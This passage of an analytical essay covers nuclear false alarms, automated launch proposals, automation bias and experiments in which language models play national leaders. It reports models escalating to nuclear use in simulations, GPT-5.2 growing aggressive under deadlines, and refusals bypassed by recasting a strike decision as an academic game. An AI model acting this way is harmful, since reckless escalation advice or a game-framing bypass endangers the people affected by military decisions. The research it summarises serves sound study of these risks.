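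A better-documented case comes from March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that one of them seemed able to reach an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

Independent sensors help less with this kind of mistake. A satellite and a radar could both correctly detect a rocket while the estimate of its destination or purpose was wrong. Whether the rule triggered a launch would depend on how its programmers had defined an attack.

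| Alarm | What the sensors detected | Rule fed directly by the sensors | Rule fed by processed warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Nothing | Would not fire | Would probably fire |
| March 1980 | Real missiles on a training flight | Depends on the predicted path | Depends on the predicted path |
| June 1980 | Nothing | Would not fire | Might fire |
| September 1983 | Five launches on satellite, nothing on radar | Would not fire | Would not fire if the two sources stayed separate |
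| 1995 | A real research rocket on radar | Depends on the predicted path and any satellite report | Depends on the same things |

These verdicts are inferences from the accounts of each alarm. They suggest that where a machine gets its data matters as much as the rule it follows.

### How far an alarm can be trusted

Even a very good sensor produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, that satellites detect 99 per cent of attacks, and that they raise one false alarm every ten years. Over 100,000 years, the satellites would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of the alarms would be real.

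The system could be set to launch only if a radar that also detects 99 per cent of attacks confirms the alarm. The radar might wrongly confirm 1 false alarm in 1,000 if its errors are unrelated to the satellites' errors, but 1 in 20 if both feed a computer with a fault that affects them together.

| Over 100,000 illustrative years | Satellites alone | Radar with independent errors | Radar with a shared fault |
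|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks that trigger a launch | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| False alarms that trigger a launch | 10,000 | 10 | 500 |
| Share of launches that answer a real attack | 1% | 91% | 16% |
| Chance of at least one false launch in 50 years | Over 99% | 0.5% | 22% |

The radar detects attacks equally well in the last two columns. The shared fault alone raises the risk of a false launch over 50 years from 1 in 200 to more than 1 in 5.

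Nobody knows the true rate of shared faults, but past errors give reason to worry about it. Two of the four alarms that led to threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 began in the computers and communications equipment behind the sensors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) also describes two cases, a day apart, in which test data from each type of sensor were passed on as real. On 5 March 1980, the computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real. The next day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data from a satellite station as if they were real. Officers caught both errors quickly because they were expecting the tests.

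False alarms may also be more frequent than one in ten years. Four threat assessment conferences took place in 18 months, about 27 times that rate. If each had been an alarm as the table defines it, a system with the shared fault would, at that rate, launch by mistake about once every seven and a half years on average. Those 18 months were unusually bad, so this estimate is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

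The share of launches that respond to a real attack depends heavily on the assumed chance of attack. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the share falls from 91 per cent to about 50 per cent. In a crisis, an attack would be more likely and an alarm more credible, but the number of false launches would not fall.

The calculation also covers only one country. In November 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign. Even if he was right, the danger was real. After the alarms of 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, and a defence official would not rule it out. If both sides had automated their responses,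 aircraft that one side launched as a precaution could have counted as evidence of attack in the other's system.

### Better software and fallible people

Supporters of automation can reply that these alarms came from crude equipment that engineers then improved. After June 1980, NORAD added checks for corrupted messages, stopped sending test messages in the format of a real attack, and gave its officers a screen showing what the other command posts were receiving. GAO put the cost of fixing the 46-cent chip and the test procedures at over $16 million. The Soviet Union rewrote its program to filter out reflections. Newer software could also flag reports of physically implausible attacks, such as missiles landing before any have been detected in flight.

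People also made mistakes. The operator in Australia set his switch to the wrong position. On 3 June, Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, because procedure called for it during a threat assessment conference. In Gates's story, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and asked for confirmation that the bombers were taking off. Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite error, and asked whether officers busy tracing false data would have recognised a real attack that followed it.

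These are good reasons to improve the software, but not to remove the person. In the example with the shared fault, if better software cuts false alarms from one every ten years to one every 100, the chance of a false launch over 50 years falls from 22 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. Without that improvement, a person who stops nine out of ten false launches would reduce the chance by the same amount. Together, they would lower it to about 0.25 per cent. However, the person may also refuse to answer a real attack, which a government that cares most about guaranteeing retaliation would consider a serious drawback.

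A person can reliably catch a false alarm only if he can check the warning against separate data from the sensors, as officers did in 1979 and 1980.

### What can be learned from alarms that ended well

The surviving record makes warning systems and their operators look safer than they were, because if one of these alarms had led to a nuclear war, there might be no archive to study. The record is also incomplete. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of the false information its computers and communications equipment sent out, though its spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year. The Soviet alarm of 1983 stayed secret until the early 1990s, and the brief American one of 28 May 1980 was unknown until the release of Brown's memo.

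Six good outcomes also prove little about human reliability. The six are the five alarms in the table and one from October 1979, when a single radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. If the people involved had a one in four chance of making a disastrous mistake in each alarm, there would still be about an 18 per cent chance of all six ending safely.

According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have launched bombers, or done worse, if a false alert had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Odom's reaction in October 1979 shows some of the strain even in peacetime. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that he told Brzezinski the call had made him wonder how to use his remaining four or five minutes.

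## Experiments on automated threats, trust in software and AI models in simulated crises

The officers who dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could check their screens against separate data. There is no historical record of how people behave when AI advises them about a nuclear attack, or when an enemy claims to have automated its launch. Researchers have therefore studied how members of the public, politicians, officers and AI models respond to invented crises. They have tested whether automation makes a threat more frightening, how readily people follow a machine's advice, and what AI models do when they play national leaders, but not whether a government would hand over launch authority.

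### Why giving up control could make a threat believable

A state might automate a launch to guarantee retaliation after a decapitation strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes an offensive reason, which is to make nuclear threats more convincing. A nuclear-armed state may doubt a threat of nuclear attack, because a leader who carried it out would probably bring retaliation on his own country. The strategist Thomas Schelling suggested that a leader could instead raise the risk of events slipping out of his control. He imagined two climbers tied together on a mountain. If one threatens to jump, the other may not believe him, but he can move closer to the edge. That raises the chance that both will fall, and the other may give in.

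The game of chicken works the same way. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the car shows that he cannot swerve. An automatic launch system could serve the same purpose. Software does not account for the harm of a nuclear war unless its programmers make it do so, and once a leader has switched it on, his enemy can no longer count on him to change his mind.

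In practice, a foreign government would struggle to tell whether the software was running, or whether the leader had kept a way to override it. For the threat to work, the leader would also have to make the system public, whereas the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

### British reactions to an automated Russian threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on two samples of the British public and on 117 members of parliament. Everyone read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia, a NATO member. Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, but does not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the warning, and said whether they wanted Britain to take part in defying it.

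They then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. People control the launch in the non-automated form, while in the automated form Russian AI systems would launch as soon as early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirms that Putin has given the order, which removes most of the doubt about whether he is bluffing. Members of the public read one form, and the MPs read both in random order.

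In the first public sample, making the threat explicit rather than vague raised the share who thought nuclear use more likely than not from 35 to 56 per cent. It lowered support for crossing Putin's line from 54 to 45 per cent. The extra effect of automating the threat varied from sample to sample. In the table, a "significant" difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
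|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Extra effect of automation on the estimated chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | 0.56 points higher, not significant |
| Extra effect on willingness to back down | 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | In the same direction, not significant | Support for crossing the line about 9 points lower |
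| Extra effect on the estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

People in the first sample read that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. This nearly told them that nobody could stop the launch, so it is unsurprising that they thought a launch more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped the sentence for the later samples to make the test harder.

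The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. Automation barely changed what they expected Russia to do, yet it made them more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when facing a machine that nobody could bargain with, or may have thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. Nine percentage points of 117 people is only about ten MPs, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

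In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the version published in the journal International Organization, Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge "somewhat inconsistent evidence" for the added effect of automation. They were less careful in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for general readers, where they wrote that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That describes the first public sample well but not the MPs, who of the three groups are closest to the people who would make the decision.

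The percentages also shouldn't be taken too literally. An MP who thought a Russian nuclear strike ten times as bad as abandoning Estonia should back down once the chance of a strike exceeded one in ten. The average MP put the chance at about one in three even after the vague warning, but still leaned towards crossing the line. Perhaps MPs care a great deal about Estonia, or survey estimates have little to do with what people would do in a crisis.

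The experiments also cover only the target's side of the dispute. A leader who set up such a system would have to accept that a radar operator's mistake about one aircraft could start a nuclear war he did not want. He could also get most of the deterrent effect without automation. On a seven-point scale of opposition to crossing the line, the automated threat raised MPs' opposition by 0.56 points compared with the vague warning, while an explicit threat without automation raised it by 0.39. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude from the MPs' answers that the incentives to automate are "somewhat limited", which seems right.

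### How far people trust the software

A leader who would never automate a launch might still accept whatever his software reported, even a false alarm. This mistake is called automation bias. The opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. It could lead an officer to dismiss a real attack.

The risk of a false launch depends heavily on the size of the bias. In the earlier example of two sensors with a shared fault, a person who stopped nine out of ten false launches left about a 2.5 per cent chance of one over 50 years. If that person were still in the loop but trusted the software so much that they stopped only half, the chance would be about 12 per cent.

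For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, some of whom received advice from a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short introductory course could make an officer too trusting. But the study did not randomly assign how much people knew about AI, so other differences between the groups might explain the pattern.

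The evidence on soldiers is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public, and presents its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The West Point group was less susceptible to the bias and had a better-calibrated view of AI, which the article attributes to training in decision-making and in AI. Selection could explain part of the difference, since people who enter a military academy differ from the public before their training.

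According to the same article, reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce algorithm aversion, so a course that teaches officers to question the software may not teach them when to believe it. The article also points out that senior commanders' decisions could bring flawed AI into use, however sensible the operators are. This matters for nuclear warning because an officer's good judgement is little use if his superiors have given him too little data or time.

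Neither experiment reproduces the conditions of a nuclear alarm. A closer test would give active-duty early-warning officers a few minutes to choose between a confident AI assessment and sensor data that contradicted it.

### Wargames about weaknesses in nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, comes closer to the question of delegation. It reports a series of wargames with 580 players, including military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some groups had a cyber weapon that exploited a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system, and some knew of a weakness in their own.

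Schwartz and Horowitz report that many of the groups that could attack the enemy's system did so, and that in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of them launched a nuclear attack. That range alone does not show that the cyber weapon caused the launches, because it would need to be compared with the rate among groups without the weapon.

Schneider and colleagues found that players who knew their own system was vulnerable did not rush to strike first, but that vulnerability encouraged pre-delegation or automation, which the researchers regard as a secondary danger. This is the most direct experimental evidence that fear for the command system makes people want a conditional trigger, and it fits the history of Eisenhower's delegation and of Perimeter. However, players in a wargame give up control only for a few hours and don't have to worry about whether their generals are loyal. The games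 are therefore better evidence that fear makes people more willing to give up control than of how often a government would do so.

Computers may also change how human players behave. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports Emery's (2021) finding that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Emery's explanation was that players need to feel the weight of a decision, and that abstraction makes this harder.

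### Early tests of language models as leaders

Rivera and colleagues used no human players. Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, ran eight imaginary nations over 14 simulated days. The same model ran all eight nations in a simulation. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. Each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyber attack.

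Developers had trained four of the five models tested (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2) to follow instructions and avoid harm. The fifth, GPT-4-Base, lacked this training. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and arms races were common. Nuclear attacks were rare. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* later claimed that all five models were willing to recommend nuclear weapons, which goes further than the paper's summary.

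Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. They warned that such details probably affected the results, and that the results should not be treated as strong evidence of how AI decision-makers would behave in general. The models are also several generations old, and the paper is now mainly of interest as the start of a line of research.

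### Nuclear use in 95 per cent of games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known recent experiment. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

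On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The main result, publicised in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, was tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent.

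The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level or a higher one.

| Level reached | Example of an option | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use | Strike a military target with a nuclear weapon | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat | Target major cities and demand surrender | 64% | 29% | 36% |
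| Strategic war | Attack the capital and population centres | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The 95 per cent figure represents 20 of the 21 games. It includes every game in which either side reached the tactical level, so it is higher than the rate for any single model. The exception must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

Payne's definition of nuclear use also includes some threats. He gave each option a number, which the models could not see, and counted everything from 450 upwards, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats. A model that threatened to destroy cities without firing anything would count as having used nuclear weapons, even though Claude once explained that it chose that threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". This probably does not affect the result much, because Payne seems to have found only three cases in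 which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If all three came from separate games in which nobody ever fired one, nuclear weapons would still have been used in 17 games, or 81 per cent.

### How the rules and prompts encouraged escalation

The scoring rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities had their full effect on territory only after either side had crossed the nuclear threshold, which gave both sides another reason to cross it. Nuclear combat reduced each side's forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A real leader who attacked an enemy's capital would have to expect the survivors to retaliate.

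The models received the results of earlier turns but not the numbers, and those results could show that restraint lost territory. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The rules make this less puzzling, because a model that made a concession would usually have lost territory.

Some of the scenarios encouraged the models to use nuclear weapons. One said that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another acknowledged the taboo against nuclear use but added that "all options must be considered" in the face of national annihilation. A model that used nuclear weapons in those games was partly following its instructions. The other scenarios were less blunt, although they also said that backing down would be disastrous. Most games still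 reached the tactical level, so the prompts explain some of the result but probably not all of it.

Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. An ordinary nuclear threat was one step below a nuclear strike, so an accident could turn a threat into a strike. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. They caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars by escalating less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. Gemini chose the third deliberately. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, takes its title from this result and criticises Payne's design of the rule. The rule is one-sided because accidents in the game could only escalate the conflict, whereas real accidents can also stop a launch, as when an order fails to arrive.

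### What deadlines did to GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2's behaviour under time pressure is the most relevant finding for nuclear command. In games without a deadline, it reached the tactical level 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75 per cent of its games. On the last turn of one game, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

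Nuclear warnings always come with a deadline, so if a developer tested a model only in slow crises, a commander might believe it was cautious and discover otherwise in the few minutes after a warning. Payne suspects that the restraint came from training in which human raters reward harmless answers, and that such training sets a high threshold for escalation instead of forbidding it. He acknowledges that he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. He also cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines included those about first strikes and regime survival.

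No humans played Payne's game, so it cannot show whether people under the same rules would have been more careful. He cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That experiment used a different game and older models, but it is some evidence that the rules were not the only cause of the models' behavior in Payne's game.

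Threats also seemed to work differently on the models than on the British respondents. After a nuclear-level action, the opposing model de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The results do not contradict each other, because Schwartz and Horowitz measured opinions while Payne measured moves in a game. But a planner who used a language model to simulate an enemy might misjudge how a human enemy would react. That could matter sooner than launch authority does, since Strategic Command wants AI to help it compare options.

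"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He is concerned that models like those he tested already advise human strategists. He also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed when Futurism covered it.

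### Different games, different results

Other researchers have found that AI players do not always escalate. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. League and Dawson expected escalation because of the earlier papers by Rivera and colleagues and by Payne, but the two sides avoided war over several turns, although they did carry out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then raised the stakes, for example by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They argue that nobody yet knows whether escalation comes from the models or from the games they play. To find out, researchers would have to change one feature at a time, such as the scoring.

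*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses this approach to test the effect of the prompt's language. Nine models each play a country competing with a rival for a fictional resource. Only the model's country has nuclear weapons, and it wins at once if it launches them. Every model receives the same history of nine rounds and chooses what to do in the tenth, so any difference in its choices between versions of the prompt must come from the language. The paper's full title implies that asking in Japanese makes a nuclear recommendation less likely.

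Several of the nine models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine took part once the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A military user could get past a refusal in the same way, perhaps unintentionally, by asking for help with an exercise. But the game framing also makes the answers harder to interpret, because a model that launches in a game it can win without consequences may not recommend a launch to an officer who describes a real attack.

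## How likely analysts think it is that AI would hold launch authority

Nuclear specialists generally doubt that any government would soon give software formal authority to launch nuclear weapons. They disagree more about systems set to launch under preset conditions, and several worry most about AI that misleads the people in charge. They know of no government plan to automate a launch, so they argue mainly from what a leader would gain or lose by automating one.

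Analysts give their judgements in words, not percentages. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought together 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), lists points on which the participants broadly agreed, but no votes or estimates. It is a useful record of informed opinion, but it isn't a survey. The Future of Life Institute, which presses governments to manage the risks of AI in nuclear decisions, paid for the event.

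### Why leaders would refuse to give AI formal authority

Vaddi told ChinaTalk that people in power, from Soviet leaders and American presidents to Mao, have really not wanted to use nuclear weapons. Such leaders will want to keep the power to hold back, which they would lose if a machine could order a strike. In mid-2021 McGuire, then at the White House, suggested promising not to use AI for nuclear decisions, and Defense Department officials asked why anyone would use it that way. Their reaction suggests that nobody there was planning to, and that they had given the idea little thought.

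Participants at the Federation's workshop disagreed about how firmly leaders would refuse to give AI launch authority. Some with government experience said that the people responsible for nuclear command avoid risks, and that national leaders, who tend to be older, might be slow to trust AI. Others replied that leaders are often more willing to accept AI than their subordinates are. If this second group is right, the refusal depends partly on who is in office.

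Fear of error is a more durable reason. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green judged in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that machine learning was too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. An enemy could fool it with altered data, and it could learn behaviour its designers never intended. They thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to be the first to adopt it for such work. AI has improved greatly since 2019, but developers still have no real nuclear attacks to train a warning program on. Horowitz also raised this problem with Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*.

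The military benefit also looks small for a country whose submarines would survive an attack. Horowitz thought the United States probably would not build an AI launch system, mainly because it is confident it could retaliate even after a slow decision. McGuire similarly argues that leaving the first decision to the president means "a very stressful few minutes", while removing him would add substantial risk for little benefit.

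McGuire is confident only about the first use of nuclear weapons in a war. Once both sides are firing them, he expects AI to make a great many decisions, possibly including decisions to fire more. He therefore does not rule out AI ordering a nuclear strike.

### The dispute over an American Dead Hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued for something close to automatic launch because the time between warning and impact is shrinking. They cited a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch, and warned that radar could miss stealthy cruise missiles. In their view, a president might therefore be unable to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order before losing the means to do so.

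Lowther and McGiffin listed three options that did not need AI. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place its own fast missiles near its rivals' borders, so that equal danger would push them into arms control. The fourth option was a system in which the president decided in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and AI then detected the attack, picked the matching response and directed the forces. They admitted that AI was "no panacea" and wrote that the choice among these options was not their main concern.

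Their system would go further than Perimeter, because it would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons. Perimeter is hard to set off with a false alarm because it waits for a nuclear explosion, which Field noted their system would not necessarily do. The proposal also casts doubt on the statement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision.

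O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the threat had changed much less than Lowther and McGiffin claimed. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long distance than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it would give leaders more warning. Its Poseidon torpedo can threaten ports but not Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. For decades, submarine-launched cruise missiles had been able to hit Washington with little warning, and the government had coped by dispersing its leaders.

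O'Brien did not answer the strongest part of the original case, the example of the six-minute hypersonic missile. Still, such an attack on Washington would not destroy submarines at sea. It would be a reason to make sure somebody outside Washington could give a valid order, which does not require a launch within six minutes.

O'Brien also doubted that software would cope with a real war. He expected an enemy to feed false data to American sensors before the fighting and attack the sensors once it began. AI had mastered the board game Go, but both players in Go can see every piece. A program cautious enough to disregard doubtful data might be no quicker than the people it replaced. He preferred mobile command posts, backup communications, an Air Force One that could refuel in flight, or sealed letters for submarine captains, as Britain uses. Such letters are a form of pre-delegation, so he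 accepted that a state may arrange its retaliation in advance as long as people carry it out.

Lowther and McGiffin published a more detailed design in March 2024, in the War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. After an election, the new president would study a range of possible attacks with his advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would show him the planned response that best fitted the attack, and he would decide. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the planned response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the enemy he had done so.

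They say this design avoids giving AI the authority to decide, because the president has already chosen the responses. But in automatic mode the software would judge whether an attack was under way and which scenario it resembled, and those judgements would determine what the United States launched.

Picking the closest scenario is also risky. Suppose a president chose a limited response to an attack by 10 missiles and an all-out response to one by 200. If the software compared only the numbers, it would answer 100 missiles with the limited strike and 110 with the all-out one. A small counting error could therefore change the response, and the president might have chosen neither for an attack of that size. The president might also have made those choices three years earlier with a different enemy in mind.

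As a safeguard, Lowther and McGiffin would have several algorithms of different design examine the same data, and a person would have to step in unless they all agreed. If three algorithms each recognised 95 per cent of real attacks and their errors were unrelated, all three would recognise only about 86 per cent. The rest would go to a person who had even less time than a president has now. Algorithms that shared the same errors would agree more often but would protect less against a false alarm.

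The most persuasive part of the proposal is that presidents should rehearse the decision and discuss their likely choices with advisers, which needs no AI or other software that could act on those choices. Lowther and McGiffin say presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would face the decision without having practised it. They concede that a president might refuse to choose responses in advance, but say nobody can know because no president has been asked.

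### Which states would be more tempted

The same argument would be more persuasive to a country that doubted it could retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues expect states with exposed forces or a fragile command system to be more willing to try risky automation than states with secure forces, which would see little point in it.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose two states each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear attack per year. One can already retaliate after 95 per cent of attacks, and the other after only half. An automatic trigger would raise both figures to 99 per cent but would launch by mistake once in 10,000 years.

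| Over 100,000 illustrative years | Secure state | Insecure state |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks suffered | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks answered without the trigger | 95 | 50 |
| Attacks answered with the trigger | 99 | 99 |
| Extra attacks answered | 4 | 49 |
| Launches by mistake | 10 | 10 |

The secure state would risk ten accidental wars to retaliate against four more attacks, while the insecure state could retaliate against 49 more for the same risk and might hope that this ability would deter many of them. The insecure state's leader could still find the trade-off appalling, but would have a reason to consider it.

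Horowitz and colleagues add two other motives. A regime that feared a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. A state facing an enemy with stronger conventional forces might threaten an automatic response to limit an attack. They consider the second less likely to lead to automation, because it would require a government with an unusually high tolerance for risk.

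McGuire draws a similar contrast between the United States and Russia. He told ChinaTalk that the American military trains its people thoroughly and trusts them to carry out a president's order, so automating the chain of command would add little. He thinks an automated system "might actually be preferable" for Russia, because its military is less professional, it does not trust its people to use the weapons, and it has more reason to doubt that its command would survive a decapitation strike.

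The designers' accounts of Perimeter support McGuire's point about decapitation more than his point about distrust of the crews. He also says Russia already has an automated system for the launch decision, which goes further than the better evidence about Perimeter supports. In the Russian case, fear pushed the state towards a conditional trigger but not to full automation.

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College in the United States, expects that rival nuclear powers may eventually let AI make launch decisions, and thinks nobody could guarantee compliance with a ban. The Russian-language outlet RTVI summarised his article in April 2026. Orlando opposes such systems and does not think they would improve security, but he argues that even the suspicion that a country had one would strengthen deterrence, because an attacker could not count on human hesitation.

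Suspicion could just as easily make a crisis worse. Participants at the Federation's workshop feared that states would assume a rival had connected its warning system directly to its missiles. A government that believed this might avoid provoking the rival, or it might try to destroy the rival's command system first.

### AI that misleads the person who decides

Shanahan considers automated launch authority one of the gravest risks, but also "relatively easy to proscribe". A government can forbid it in a sentence, but would find it much harder to list every sensor, intelligence report and planning tool through which AI might affect what a president believes. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, in the assessments behind nuclear options, and he warns that there may be no time to ask about it in a real crisis.

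Jon Wolfsthal, who directs the Federation's work on global risks, wrote in a paper for the workshop that even a screen's appearance could matter. A green box with the words "missile fueling identified" conveys far less urgency than a flashing red one with a warning that the enemy is preparing to launch, though both might describe the same satellite image. Horowitz and colleagues fault Stanislav Petrov's equipment in 1983 for displaying "launch" and "missile strike" when the satellite had measured only a flash. Reporting a flash would have been more accurate, but the officer would have had to work out what it meant.

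Wolfsthal still names giving AI authority to use nuclear weapons as the clearest example of a worrying use of AI. He and Shanahan think bad advice from AI is harder to notice and forbid than an automatic launch, but they do not treat it as worse.

People have already made fatal mistakes of this kind with simpler software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues report that people kept the final decision to fire in both cases but believed incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators described a culture of "trusting the system without question". Field mentions a study of pilots who said they would never act on an automated report of an engine fire without other evidence. In a simulator, they acted on such a report alone, then told the researchers that there had been other evidence.

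An example from nuclear strategy is VRYAN, a computer program the KGB developed to compare American and Soviet strength and calculate when Soviet leaders would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' fears, which the results then seemed to confirm. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Soviet leaders, many of whom had trained as engineers, may have trusted the program because it produced numbers. VRYAN could not launch weapons, but it may have contributed to Soviet fear in 1983 of an American first strike.

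Automation bias can also change a person's role without any change in the rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that someone who formally makes the final decision may come to defer to the machine so much that he only watches it decide. In the terms used for weapons, he would have moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop."

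This route does not require a leader to give up power, and AI is already in use around nuclear command. The workshop's participants agreed that some early-warning and signal-processing systems already used AI, mostly in older, rule-based forms. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting large streams of data. His statement does not show that AI now shapes the warnings a president would receive. Daryl Kimball, who quotes him in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), expects such integration to make miscalculation more likely because people will lose effective control.

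There is good reason to think that AI is more likely to influence a nuclear decision than to hold the authority to make one. It is much less certain that such influence would cause a war. For that to happen, the software would have to be wrong about something important, the people around it would have to miss the error, and the leader would have to be ready to launch.

### Whether limited use would give leaders more time

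Some opponents of an automatic launch want more AI in nuclear work. O'Brien gives the example of the Aleksandrovsk, a Soviet cargo ship that American intelligence photographed in 1962 at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads. Later photographs showed the ship unloading in Cuba. Together, the photographs were strong evidence of warheads on the island, but CIA analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had ended. During the crisis, American leaders had been planning to bomb and invade Cuba. Software that linked the photographs in time could have warned them of the danger, and analysts could have checked the connection by looking at the pictures.

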